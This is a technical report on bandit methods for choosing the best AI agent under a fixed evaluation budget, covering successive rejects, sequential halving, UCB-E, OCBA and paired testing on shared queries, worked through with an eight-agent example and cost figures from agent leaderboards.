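# Adaptive query selection for choosing the best AI agent under a fixed evaluation budget

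## The problem of choosing an agent with a limited number of test runs

Adaptive query selection is a family of methods for comparing AI agents when an evaluator has too few test runs to try every agent on every problem. The evaluator uses the results so far to choose which agent to test next and which problem to give it. The aim is to find the best agent, or one very close to it, with a fraction of the runs that complete testing would need. The underlying statistics predate AI agents and come from the multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines with arms to pull, in which someone faces several options with unknown average payoffs and learns about each option only by trying it.

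In this report, an agent is a language model together with its scaffold and settings, tested as one system. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a working loop. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* follows the same convention, which is useful because the scaffold can affect performance. Princeton University's *HAL* leaderboard reports that the model Claude Opus 4.5 was much better at reproducing published research in the Claude Code scaffold than in an older one. A team with three models and three scaffolds therefore has nine candidates.

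A query, also called a task, item, example or question, is one test problem given to an agent. A run is one attempt by one agent at one query. A benchmark is a fixed collection of queries with a way of grading them.

### What it costs to test everything

The best public accounts of what agent testing costs come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project that tests agents under common conditions. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, describe 21,730 runs across 9 models and 9 benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000 in total, a little under $2 each. Ndzomga (2026) notes in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* that HAL still tried at most two scaffolds per benchmark and put each combination of scaffold and model through the queries only once. The cheapest benchmark averaged $13 per evaluation,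 and the most expensive, Online Mind2Web, averaged more than $450. The HAL team did not test Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because it estimated the cost at about $20,000.

The same agent may also solve a query on one run and fail it on the next. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that running each agent eight times on each query, at HAL's scale, would cost roughly $320,000. The HAL site now lists 26,597 runs, and the team has paused adding new models while it works on measuring reliability.

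Newer models are no cheaper to evaluate. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports June 2026 prices for one pass, in which one agent attempts every query of a benchmark once. On the 500 queries of SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair real bugs in open-source software, a pass cost $715 with Claude 5, $760 with GPT-5.5 and $935 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, all in the same scaffold. At those prices, one round with eight agents costs roughly $5,700 to $7,500, and a development team may want a new round after every change to a prompt or a tool.

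### The score matrix, and two ways of being wrong

The score matrix is a table with a row for each agent, a column for each query and a score in each cell, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. Complete testing fills every cell, but an evaluator on a budget starts with a mostly empty table and can fill in only a few. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026) states the problem in this form for language models, with *m* models, *n* queries and a budget of *T* calls. The aim is to maximise the probability of naming the model with the highest row average.

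An agent may score differently on a second run of the same query, so its true mean score has to average over repeated runs as well as queries. If the benchmark is only a sample of the work the agent will do later, even a full row of scores gives just an estimate of how well the agent will do that work, which is what the buyer cares about.

The evaluation budget is the total number of runs, gradings or dollars that the evaluator may spend on comparing agents. It excludes the cost of using the chosen agent afterwards, which *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) treats as a separate deployment budget.

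Best-arm identification is the problem of finding the option with the highest mean from a limited number of noisy samples. *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Audibert, Bubeck and Munos, 2010) formalizes this problem for "arms", which here are agents. The true mean score of agent *i* is μᵢ, and that of the best agent is μ*.

- The **gap** of agent *i* is Δᵢ = μ* − μᵢ.
- The **error probability** is the chance that the agent finally chosen is not the best one.
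- The **simple regret** is μ* minus the true mean score of the chosen agent, that is, how far the choice falls short.

*Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck and Munos, 2008) uses the name simple regret, which distinguishes the quantity from cumulative regret, the sum of losses over all of testing. Audibert and colleagues explain the difference with medical examples. In a trial for a severe disease, every patient given the worse treatment is a loss. With a cosmetic product, testing ends before sales begin, so only the product that is finally sold matters. Choosing an agent resembles the cosmetic case because a bad score during testing does no harm beyond the price of the run.

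Error probability counts every wrong choice equally, while simple regret measures how far the chosen agent's score falls below the best agent's. If a buyer picks an agent that scores half a percentage point below the best, that counts as an error, but the simple regret is only 0.005. For scores between 0 and 1, expected simple regret is at most the error probability, and at least the error probability times the gap between the best and second-best agents.

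### Scoring one agent, ranking them all, picking the best

Testing can serve several goals, and data that suit one may be poor for another.

To estimate one agent's score, the evaluator needs a sample with easy and hard queries in about their true proportions, which random sampling provides. Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating More with Less* that random sampling gives unbiased estimates of an agent's success rate, meaning that the estimates are neither too high nor too low on average.

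A subset of queries can rank agents correctly even if it misestimates their scores. For example, a subset that raises every agent's score by ten points leaves their order unchanged. Ndzomga tested this by predicting agents' full-benchmark results from subsets of queries across eight benchmarks. In the most favorable test, the predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in agents' scores, but with random splits of the agents, that fell to 54%. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical, stayed between 0.90 and 0.96 throughout.

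Picking the best agent is easier than ranking them all in one respect, because the order below first place doesn't matter and runs that only settle that order are wasted. But a ranking that is mostly right can still put the wrong agent first. Even in the weakest of Ndzomga's settings, the best choice of queries put 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. With eight agents, about three of the 28 pairs would be wrong, and if one of those is the top two, the evaluator picks the wrong agent. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) includes this distinction in its error measure for game-playing and other agents. The measure combines the share of the true top *k* agents that a method misses with the number of pairs in the wrong order, and when *k* is 1, only the share missed counts.

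### Paying for runs or paying for grades

The methods an evaluator can use depend on what the budget pays for. Often the run is expensive and grading it costs almost nothing. For example, a coding agent may work on a bug for many steps before a test suite automatically checks the repair. Anthropic describes such code-based graders as fast and cheap. The evaluator then knows nothing about a cell of the score matrix before paying for the run.

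In the other situation, answers are cheap to produce but expensive to grade. A language model can answer a medical question for very little, but a qualified person has to judge whether the answer is right. Anthropic lists human graders as expensive, slow and often dependent on access to experts. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2025) studies this situation for models rather than agents, using 23 datasets and a budget counted in labels. The evaluator can collect every candidate's answers first and see where they differ before paying for any grades. If all the candidates give the same answer to a question, grading it won't help the evaluator choose between them.

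In some agent tests, the choice of grader can determine whether running the agent or grading its work costs more. PaperBench, for example, asks agents to replicate machine-learning papers from scratch. By Hugging Face's figures, a run with the model o1 costs about $400 per paper in model fees. Grading costs $66 per paper if the smaller model o3-mini is the judge, and about $830, roughly twice the cost of the run, if o1 is.

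In either case the evaluator has to decide which agent to test next, which query to give it, how to compute scores from the results, and when to stop. Lanctot and colleagues divide the work similarly, into choosing a task, choosing agents and updating the ranking. *Open Problem* (2023) adds the stopping rule, for the version of the problem in which the experimenter may stop at any time. The selection rule is the formula that chooses the next query, or the next agent and query. Plain averages of the results will give misleading scores if one agent happened to get the harder queries.

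### Eight agents and 480 runs

The simplest plan is to split the budget equally among the agents, test each one on random queries and average its results. To see how well this works, suppose eight agents, A to H, have the true success rates shown in the table, but the evaluator does not know them. With a budget of 480 runs, each agent gets 60 queries, drawn at random from a large pool and separately for each agent.

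| Agent | True success rate | Gap | Standard error with 60 runs | Chance of outscoring A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | – | 0.059 | – |
| B | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.062 | 28% |
| C | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.063 | 12% |
| D | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.065 | 1% |
| E | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.064 | 0.2% |
| F | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.063 | under 0.1% |
| G | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.062 | under 0.1% |
| H | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.059 | under 0.1% |

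Agent A will rarely score exactly 70% on its 60 queries. One draw of queries might give 63% and another 75%. The standard error is the typical size of this scatter, or more strictly, the standard deviation of the observed rate over many repeated draws. For a true success rate *p* and *n* runs, it equals √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which gives √(0.70 × 0.30/60) = 0.059 for A and √(0.65 × 0.35/60) = 0.062 for B.

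What matters for the choice is the difference between the two observed rates, and both of them wobble. When two errors are independent, their squares add:

√(0.70 × 0.30/60 + 0.65 × 0.35/60) = √(0.0035 + 0.0038) ≈ 0.085

The true gap of 0.05 is therefore only 0.05/0.085 ≈ 0.59 standard errors. With 60 runs per agent, the observed difference roughly follows a bell curve centred on the true gap, so about 72% of the curve's area lies above zero. The equal split therefore puts A ahead of B about 72% of the time and B ahead the other 28%.

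C can also finish ahead of A. Over all eight agents, A finishes first about two times in three, so the error probability is about one third. The expected simple regret is much smaller, around 0.02, because the wrong winner is nearly always B or C.

Adding runs improves accuracy only slowly. To order A and B correctly 95% of the time, the standard error of the difference must be about 0.030. That takes about 474 runs per agent, so A alone would use up nearly the whole budget. Because the standard error shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of runs, detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many runs. Audibert and colleagues likewise say that telling two means apart takes on the order of 1/Δ² samples, where Δ is the gap between them.

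### Where the runs go to waste

Agents D to H took 300 of the 480 runs, though none of them had much more than a 1% chance of outscoring A. If the evaluator had known that only A and B mattered, giving each 240 runs would have raised the chance of ranking them correctly from 72% to about 88%. The evaluator can't know this at the start, but it becomes fairly clear as results come in, and methods that eliminate trailing agents use those results to reallocate runs. According to Audibert and colleagues, an equal split is optimal for two agents, so the problem arises only with three or more.

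Random sampling also spends money on queries that cannot help to compare the agents. Ndzomga prefers queries of middling difficulty because a query that nearly every agent solves, or nearly none does, gives little information about which agent is better. When two agents face the same queries, their scores differ only because of discordant queries, on which one agent succeeds and the other fails. If the queries are drawn separately for each agent, the scores may also differ because one agent got sixty easier queries.

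A fixed benchmark gives every agent the same queries, so no agent gets an easier set by luck, but the evaluator pays for every run, whether or not it helps identify the best agent. Srinivasan and Menzies examined HAL's records of 34 agent passes over 48 shared queries from a small version of SWE-bench Verified, which cost $5,399.89 in total. On 20 of the 48 queries, fewer than 30% of the attempts succeeded. A run on one of these hard queries cost $4.38 on average, compared with $2.59 for the 27 queries of medium difficulty, so the hard queries took about 55% of the money. Not all of this money was wasted, because a query that only the strongest agents solve is very good for finding the best agent, but a query that every agent fails doesn't help tell them apart.

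Despite that spending, the statistical test could not separate 225 of the 561 pairs of agents, partly because 48 queries are too few to confirm small differences. Suppose two agents disagree on *m* queries and the same agent wins every time. If the two were equally good, a result that lopsided would have probability 2 × (1/2)^*m*, which first drops below the customary 5% at *m* = 6. The smallest difference the test can confirm on 48 queries is therefore 6/48, or 12.5 percentage points. Real agents each win some of the disagreements, and Srinivasan and Menzies estimate from simulations that the true difference must be 20.7 points before the test detects it 80% of the time.

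A and B are 5 points apart. Even in the ideal case, where B never solves a query that A fails, confirming an observed difference of that size would take 120 queries run on both agents. The evaluator could lengthen the benchmark, but that would mean running the extra queries on H as well as on A.

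## Dividing the runs among the agents

An evaluator with eight agents and 480 runs wants to drop the weak agents early and spend the remaining runs on the leaders. But a strong agent can look weak after a few runs if it happened to draw hard queries. Dropping agents sooner leaves more runs for the final comparison but raises the chance of eliminating the best agent.

Statisticians call this problem fixed-budget best-arm identification. The evaluator sets the number of runs in advance and tries to minimize the probability of choosing the wrong agent. In the fixed-confidence setting, the evaluator instead sets that error probability and keeps testing until the evidence is strong enough. Balagopalan, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* that a fixed-budget method does not have to certify its answer. After 480 runs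 it picks an agent, but it may not estimate how likely that agent is to be the best.

Suppose each agent gets its own random queries, as in the equal split. Each run then succeeds independently, with probability equal to the agent's true success rate. Giving the remaining agents the same queries can reduce the noise further, but the evaluator still has to decide how many runs each agent gets.

### Sequential halving

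The simplest elimination method is sequential halving, which Karnin, Koren and Somekh (2013) introduced in *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*. It divides the budget equally among log₂ *K* rounds, where *K* is the number of agents, rounding up if necessary. In each round the remaining agents get equal numbers of runs, and the lower-scoring half then drops out. Eight agents need three rounds of 160 runs:

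- In round 1, all eight agents get 20 runs each, and the four with the lowest scores drop out.
- In round 2, the remaining four get 40 runs each, and two more drop out.
- In round 3, the two finalists get 80 runs each, and the one with the higher score wins.

Each finalist gets 20 + 40 + 80 = 140 runs, compared with 60 under the equal split. If the finalists are A and B, the standard error of the difference between them falls from 0.085 to 0.056, and A scores higher about 81% of the time instead of 72%.

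That figure applies when the evaluator scores the finalists on all 140 runs. The original algorithm ranks agents only on the current round's results, as Khair and Komiyama (2026) note in *Rethinking Successive Rejects Algorithms*. Ignoring the earlier results simplifies the mathematics, because each round is then a fresh test. But it leaves only 80 runs per finalist, which lowers the chance of ordering A and B correctly to about 75%.

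A also has to reach the final. It lands in the bottom half after round 1 about 2% of the time, and round 2 is riskier because B and C can both outscore it. Overall, A wins roughly three times in four if the evaluator keeps all the results, and about 70% of the time if only the current round counts. The equal split already picks A about two times in three, so discarding old results would remove most of the advantage of halving.

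### Successive rejects

Successive rejects, from Audibert and colleagues, removes one agent at a time. It has *K* − 1 phases. In each phase the remaining agents get equal numbers of runs, and the one with the lowest average over all its runs so far drops out. The phases have different lengths. By the end of phase *k*, each remaining agent has had a total of

n_k = ⌈ (n − K) / (L(K) · (K + 1 − k)) ⌉

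runs, where *n* is the budget, the brackets mean rounding up, and

L(K) = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K.

The constant L(*K*), which grows roughly like the natural logarithm of *K*, keeps the total within the budget. For eight agents it is 2.218. With 480 runs, the formula becomes 212.8/(9 − *k*), rounded up:

| Phase | Agents remaining | New runs per agent | Total runs per agent | Runs used in phase |
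|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 27 | 27 | 216 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 31 | 28 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 36 | 30 |
| 4 | 5 | 7 | 43 | 35 |
| 5 | 4 | 11 | 54 | 44 |
| 6 | 3 | 17 | 71 | 51 |
| 7 | 2 | 36 | 107 | 72 |

The phases use 476 runs, and the remaining four runs can go to the finalists. The first phase uses nearly half the budget, before any agent drops out. With 107 runs each, A and B finish in the right order about 78% of the time, slightly less often than under halving.

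But successive rejects is less likely to remove A early on. It removes A in phase 1 only if A has the worst score of all eight agents, whereas halving removes A in its first round if A is in the bottom four. The two effects roughly cancel out in this example, and successive rejects, like halving, picks A about three times in four.

Both methods require the budget in advance, because it determines when they eliminate agents. If the evaluator later finds money for another 300 runs, they will have eliminated agents too early. Komiyama, Jang and Honda (2025), in *Rate-optimal Design for Anytime Best Arm Identification*, say that the usual workaround, restarting with a doubled budget, wastes data by discarding earlier samples. Their alternative, Almost Tracking, keeps every sample, eliminates no agents and doesn't require the budget in advance. However, Khair and Komiyama describe the constant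 in its guarantee as impractically large.

### Measuring how hard the choice is

Eight agents are easier to tell apart when their success rates are widely spaced than when they are nearly tied. Two numbers, H₁ and H₂, summarise how hard the agents are to tell apart. Both are based on the number of runs needed to detect a gap Δ between two success rates, which is on the order of 1/Δ².

H₁ adds up 1/Δᵢ² over the agents. The best agent has no gap to itself, so authors differ on what to do with it. Audibert and colleagues give it the smallest gap in the field, on the reasoning that the best agent needs as much testing as its closest rival. In the running example, A and B then contribute 400 each, C contributes 100, and D to H together contribute about 67:

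H₁ = 400 + 400 + 100 + 25 + 16 + 11.1 + 8.2 + 6.3 ≈ 967

Other authors leave out the best agent's term, which gives about 567. The larger figure is H₁ here unless stated otherwise.

H₂ looks for the hardest group at the top of the ranking. For the *i* best agents, it takes *i* divided by the squared gap of the *i*-th best, and then picks the largest of these values:

H₂ = max over *i* of i / Δ₍ᵢ₎²

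The top two agents give 2/0.05² = 800, the top three give 3/0.10² = 300, and all eight give 8/0.40² = 50. So H₂ = 800, and almost all of the difficulty comes from telling A and B apart.

When H₁ includes the best agent, it always lies between H₂ and L(*K*) × H₂, which are 800 and about 1,774 here. H₁ can fall below H₂ if the best agent is left out, as it does here, at 567, so it helps to check which convention each paper uses before combining their formulas.

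H₁ also roughly indicates the budget a problem needs. Audibert and colleagues ran seven simulated experiments with 4 to 30 options, setting the number of samples close to H₁ in each. Their methods' error probabilities were of about the same order of magnitude across the experiments, although the problems were very different. By that standard, 480 runs is about half of what the running example needs.

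### UCB-E

Elimination methods never return to an agent they have dropped. UCB-E, short for Upper Confidence Bound Exploration and also from Audibert and colleagues, keeps every agent available. Before each run it computes an index for each agent:

index = average score so far + √(a / N)

Here *N* is the number of runs the agent has had, and *a* is a constant the evaluator chooses. The agent with the highest index gets the next run. An untested agent has an infinite index, so every agent gets at least one run. When the budget runs out, the evaluator picks the agent with the highest average, without the added term.

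The added term favors agents that have had few runs. Suppose *a* = 2. If A has solved 70% of 50 queries, its index is 0.70 + √(2/50) = 0.90. If D has solved 50% of 10 queries, its index is 0.50 + √(2/10) = 0.95, so D gets the next run despite its lower score. If D stays at 50%, its index drops below A's after three more runs.

The constant *a* controls how evenly the runs are spread among the agents. If *a* is very large, the added term outweighs the scores and UCB-E splits the runs equally. If *a* is too small and the best agent does badly in its first few runs, UCB-E may never run it again, leaving its low average uncorrected.

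Audibert and colleagues prove their best bound for *a* = (25/36) × (*n* − *K*)/H₁, but H₁ depends on the gaps that the evaluator is trying to discover. In the running example, this value of *a* is about 0.34. If the observed scores matched the true success rates exactly, it would give about 388 runs to A, 54 to B, 20 to C and a handful to each of the others. With *a* = 2, which is close to one of the larger settings in their experiments, A would get about 248 runs, B 102 and C 55. The division of runs therefore depends heavily on *a*, which the evaluator has no reliable way to choose in advance.

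Audibert and colleagues tried estimating H₁ as the results arrive. Their version, Adaptive UCB-E, updates the estimate whenever successive rejects would drop an agent. With its tuning constant set to 1, it beat successive rejects in all their experiments, including one designed to make it fail. But they could not prove a comparable guarantee and doubted that one holds in general.

UCB-E can also be slow for agents, because it needs the result of each run before it can choose the next, and one agent run may take minutes or hours. An elimination method can do all the runs in a phase in parallel. Later methods for language models combine the UCB-E index with predictions of the missing scores.

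### The older rule from simulation research

Engineers who compare designs by computer simulation have long faced the same problem. A factory planner, for example, may have ten possible layouts, a noisy simulation of each, and time for a limited number of runs. Simulation researchers call this problem ranking and selection, and their best-known method for it is optimal computing budget allocation (OCBA).

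OCBA gives the proportions in which to divide the runs if the success rates are known. Write σᵢ for the standard deviation of one score from agent *i*, which is √(*p*(1 − *p*)) for a success rate *p*. Each agent other than the best should get runs in proportion to its noise and in inverse proportion to its squared gap:

Nᵢ ∝ σᵢ² / Δᵢ²

The best agent *b* takes part in every comparison, so its share depends on all the others:

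N_b = σ_b × √( Σ Nᵢ² / σᵢ² ), summing over the other agents

The logic is easiest to see in the version that Goldberger (2026) sets out in *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification*, where every score has a variance of 1. Suppose the best agent gets a fraction ω_b of the runs and a rival gets ω_j. As the budget grows, the chance that the rival outscores the best agent shrinks exponentially, at the rate

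[ω_b ω_j / (ω_b + ω_j)] × Δ_j² / 2.

The rival with the lowest rate determines the overall error, so the best division raises the lowest rate as far as possible. If the best agent has many more runs than any single rival, the fraction in brackets is close to ω_j. Equalizing the rates then means giving each rival runs in proportion to 1/Δ², as OCBA does.

The next table shows how each method divides the 480 runs. The figures for the two elimination methods are based on the assumption that agents drop out in order of their true success rates, lowest first.

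| Agent | Equal split | Successive rejects | Sequential halving | OCBA proportions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 107 | 140 | 196 |
| B | 60 | 107 | 140 | 197 |
| C | 60 | 71 | 60 | 52 |
| D | 60 | 54 | 60 | 14 |
| E | 60 | 43 | 20 | 9 |
| F | 60 | 36 | 20 | 6 |
| G | 60 | 31 | 20 | 4 |
| H | 60 | 27 | 20 | 3 |
| Chance that A outscores B | 72% | 78% | 81% | 86% |

At this budget, OCBA's proportions are a poor choice, even though OCBA looks best in the bottom row. The rule evens out the evidence against the rivals, which leaves each of D to H with about a 7% chance of outscoring A, because an agent with three runs can easily get lucky on two or three of them. Across all seven rivals these chances add up, and A finishes first only a little more than half the time, less often than under the equal split. With a much larger budget the problem disappears, because a weak agent is then very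 unlikely to outscore A by luck.

The evaluator doesn't know the gaps in advance, so OCBA starts by giving every agent the same number of runs, say 20. It estimates the gaps and noise from these runs, allocates another batch according to the formula, and repeats. The initial batch also protects against lucky scores from agents that have hardly been tested.

Goldberger proves that, with three or more options, no method can learn the right proportions along the way and always do as well as if it had known them from the start. For any method whose error probability eventually goes to zero, there is some problem on which the error shrinks more slowly than under the best fixed proportions for that problem. With eight agents, the rate on that problem is at most about 60% of the ideal, by Goldberger's formula. The proof covers success-or-failure scores as well as bell-curve noise. It uses a family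 of problems that each require heavy testing of different options, so no single division of the budget suits them all.

Adaptive testing can still beat an equal split. Goldberger cites a 2025 elimination method by Imbens and colleagues that dominates equal sampling when there are three or more options and the noise is normally distributed with the same variance for each. Both Goldberger and Imbens and colleagues compare methods by how fast errors shrink as the budget becomes very large.

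### What theory guarantees

For successive rejects, Audibert and colleagues prove that

error probability ≤ [K(K − 1)/2] × exp( −(n − K) / (L(K) · H₂) ).

The error therefore shrinks exponentially as the budget grows, and more slowly for harder problems. The method does not need to know H₂ to have this guarantee. With eight agents, 480 runs and H₂ = 800, the bound is

28 × exp(−472/1,774) ≈ 28 × 0.77 ≈ 21.

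Because a probability can't exceed 1, the bound guarantees nothing until it drops below 1, at about 5,900 runs. It drops below 5% at about 11,200 runs.

The bounds for the other methods are also above 1. *An Algorithm for Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification with Combinatorial Exploration* (Parupudi and Ghatak, 2025) lists a bound for sequential halving of 3 log₂ *K* × exp(−*n*/(8 H₂ log₂ *K*)), which is about 8.8 here. Its bound for the equal split is about 6.5. Bounds this loose are no help in choosing a method, since the equal split has the lowest bound of the three but the highest error probability in the running example.

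Audibert and colleagues show that the dependence on H₂ is close to unavoidable. Even if the evaluator knew the list of success rates and only had to find out which agent had which, no method could make the error shrink much faster than exp(−*cn*/H₂) for every assignment of rates to agents, where *c* is a constant. This result left open whether the extra factor L(*K*), roughly log *K*, was a weakness of successive rejects or of the proof of its guarantee.

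Carpentier and Locatelli (2016) settled the question in *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem*. They proved that for any method there is at least one problem on which

error probability ≥ (1/6) × exp( −400 n / (log(K) · H) ),

where H is the version of H₁ without the best agent's term. Many researchers had expected that some method would achieve an error of about exp(−*n*/H) on every problem. The result rules that out and shows that successive rejects is as good as possible in this worst-case sense, apart from constant factors.

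The log *K* factor arises because the evaluator doesn't know how hard the problem is. If the evaluator knows H₁, UCB-E with the right *a* has a bound without this factor in the exponent. Otherwise, the evaluator has to allow for several possibilities. If only two agents are close, the final comparison needs most of the runs, but if all eight are close, the main risk is dropping the best agent in the first elimination. Successive rejects covers each case by giving every remaining agent a number of runs proportional to 1/*s* by the time *s* agents remain. The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... + 1/*K* grows like log *K*, so the budget has to be larger by about that factor.

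In the fixed-confidence setting, this penalty disappears for small error probabilities because the evaluator can keep testing when the problem turns out to be hard. Balagopalan and colleagues show that the penalty for working to a fixed budget is at most logarithmic factors. They turn any fixed-confidence method with a suitable guarantee into a fixed-budget one by splitting the budget into stages. The first stage runs the method with a tiny error probability and stops if it runs out of samples. Later stages allow progressively larger error probabilities, and the evaluator accepts the first answer from any stage.

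Log *K* is about 2.1 for eight agents and 4.6 for 100. The constants in the upper and lower bounds are too far apart for these figures to be exact budget multipliers. Carpentier and Locatelli's theorem also requires a budget of at least about 7,000 runs for eight agents.

### Why the methods work when the bounds promise nothing

The successive-rejects bound is loose mainly because it relies on Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on the chance that an average strays far from its true value. For the final comparison of A and B, with 107 runs each, the inequality gives an upper limit of 77% on the chance of ranking them in the wrong order, but the actual chance is about 22%.

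The proof then adds up the probabilities of 28 possible mistakes, treating each as if it were as likely as the worst. For example, the probability that H outscores A after 27 runs each is about 0.1%, but the bound uses 77%.

The proof also overestimates the chance of error because it counts the best agent as eliminated whenever a single weaker agent outscores it. In fact, an agent is eliminated only if it scores below every other remaining agent. *Best Arm Identification with Fixed Budget* (Wang, Tzeng and Proutiere, 2023) accounts for this. For three agents with success rates of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, its analysis raises the guaranteed rate at which the error shrinks per sample from 0.16 to 0.21.

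Direct calculation shows that with about 2,100 runs, successive rejects would give A and B about 474 runs each, enough to order them correctly 95% of the time. C would rarely affect the result. The bound requires more than five times as many runs to guarantee the same error probability.

Elimination beats an equal split in simulations of a wide range of problems. In all seven of Audibert and colleagues' experiments, successive rejects made substantially fewer errors than an equal split. All these simulations used artificial options with fixed success rates rather than models or agents.

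Researchers agree less about which elimination method is best. Karnin and colleagues report that their method, sequential halving, outperformed the leading methods of 2013 and scaled better as problems grew. But when Wang and colleagues simulated 55 options, 40,000 times for each budget, sequential halving picked the wrong option 10.2% of the time with 3,000 samples, compared with 5.5% for successive rejects. With 5,000 samples, the figures were 3.2% and 1.3%. Sequential halving discards old results, which may explain part of the difference.

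Wang and colleagues also tested their own method, Continuous Rejects, which drops the lowest-scoring option as soon as it is far enough behind, rather than waiting for the end of a phase. The required gap shrinks as the budget is spent. The more aggressive of its two versions compares the lowest score with the average of the others, and had error rates of 4.7% with 3,000 samples and 0.6% with 5,000. The cautious version, which compares the lowest score with the next-lowest, did worse than successive rejects with 3,000 samples, at 7.1%, and slightly better with 5,000, at 1.1%.

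This approach is appealing for evaluating agents. If H has solved 2 of its first 15 queries while every other agent has solved at least 6, the evaluator gains little by giving H 12 more scheduled runs.

### A new schedule for successive rejects

Khair and Komiyama kept successive rejects unchanged except for the lengths of its phases. They asked which fixed schedule of lengths gives the best worst-case guarantee relative to H₁, defined here without the best agent's term.

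Their starting point is again that the best agent drops out only if it trails all the others. This is much less likely with eight agents remaining than with two, so the early eliminations are safer than the original schedule assumes. When *s* agents remain, the new schedule gives each a total number of runs proportional to 2*s*/(*s* − 1)² instead of 1/*s*. In full, the total per agent is

1 + ⌊ ((n − K) / D) × 2s/(s − 1)² ⌋,

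where the brackets mean rounding down and *D* is a constant that keeps the total within the budget. For eight agents *D* is about 12.2, and 480 runs work out as follows:

| Agents remaining | Original: total runs per agent | New: total runs per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 27 | 13 |
| 7 | 31 | 16 |
| 6 | 36 | 19 |
| 5 | 43 | 25 |
| 4 | 54 | 35 |
| 3 | 71 | 58 |
| 2 | 107 | 155 |

The finalists get 155 runs each instead of 107. If they are A and B, this raises the chance of ordering them correctly from 78% to 83%. But the first agent drops out after 13 runs instead of 27.

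Khair and Komiyama prove that, when all scores have equal bell-curve noise, the new schedule achieves at least 11/12 of the best worst-case rate possible for any adaptive method. The original schedule falls towards 1/4 of that rate as the number of options grows. For eight agents, their formulas give between 64% and 69% of the best possible rate for the original schedule and at least 93% for the new one, an improvement of about 1.45 times rather than 4.

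The new schedule made fewer errors than the other on 10 of 12 simulated problems, and the difference was statistically clear on nine. The problems had 31 to 80 options each, and two used averages taken from real recommendation data. On the problem based on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, the error rate was 18.3% with the new schedule and 24.9% with the other.

On one problem, though, the new schedule had an error rate of 15.9%, against 5.0% for the original. One option had a mean of 1.0 and the other 39 all had a mean of 0.8. With so many options equally close to the best, most of the risk of eliminating the best one comes early, and the new schedule had taken only 27 samples of each option before the first elimination, compared with 53 under the original. Parupudi and Ghatak find that when the gaps are equal, even the equal split has a slightly better guarantee than either elimination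 method.

An evaluator can often guess which situation applies. If the candidates are different models in different scaffolds, their success rates are probably spread out, so it makes sense to save runs for the final comparison. If they are 40 small variations on one prompt, most may be nearly tied, so the original schedule is safer.

A and B perform so similarly that no schedule can make the choice between them much more reliable. Even if these two shared the whole budget, the wrong one would still win about 12% of the time. Reducing that error rate on the same budget requires runs that give more information about the difference between the two agents.

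## Testing the remaining agents on the same queries

Runs give more information about the difference between two agents if both attempt the same queries, a design statisticians call a paired comparison. The evaluator can draw one random list of queries and give each query in turn to every remaining agent. An easy query then tends to raise both agents' scores and a hard one tends to lower both, so the difference between them changes little.

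### The variance of a difference

Let A and B stand for the two agents' scores on one randomly drawn query, 1 for success and 0 for failure. Write *a* for the distance of A's score from A's true mean, and *b* likewise for B. The difference A − B then misses the true gap by *a* − *b*, and

(a − b)² = a² + b² − 2ab.

Averaging over all queries gives

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

The covariance is the average of *ab*. It is positive when the two agents tend to succeed on the same queries, which reduces the noise in the difference. If each agent's queries are drawn separately, the covariance is zero and the variances add.

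Pass/fail scores allow a simpler form. A − B is 1 when only A succeeds, −1 when only B succeeds and 0 when they get the same result. Its square is therefore 1 on discordant queries and 0 on all others, so the average square is the share of discordant queries, *d*. A variance is the average square minus the square of the average, which here is the gap Δ:

Var(A − B) = d − Δ².

Suppose the top two agents in the running example overlap like this:

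| | B succeeds | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 60% | 10% | 70% |
| A fails | 5% | 25% | 30% |
| Total | 65% | 35% | 100% |

With separate queries, the variance is 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.4375. The covariance is 0.60 − 0.70 × 0.65 = 0.145, so shared queries reduce the variance to 0.4375 − 2 × 0.145 = 0.1475. With 15% of queries discordant, the shorter formula gives the same result, 0.15 − 0.05² = 0.1475.

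The number of queries needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance, so testing both agents on the same queries takes about a third as many. Ordering A and B correctly 95% of the time takes about 160 shared queries, instead of 474 separate queries for each agent. Running both agents on the shared queries takes 320 runs, which fits within the budget of 480.

The next table shows the chance that A outscores B under the plans already described, counting a tie as half.

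| Plan | Runs for A and for B | Separate queries | Shared queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 60 | 72% | 84% |
| Successive rejects | 107 | 78% | 91% |
| Sequential halving | 140 | 81% | 94% |
| Successive rejects, new schedule | 155 | 83% | 95% |

An equal split with shared queries ranks A and B correctly more often than sequential halving with separate queries. Sharing queries also makes A less likely to be eliminated early. If C overlaps with A as strongly as B does, C's chance of outscoring A after 60 runs drops from 12% to about 2%. A wins overall about 90% of the time when halving uses shared queries, compared with about 75% for halving alone.

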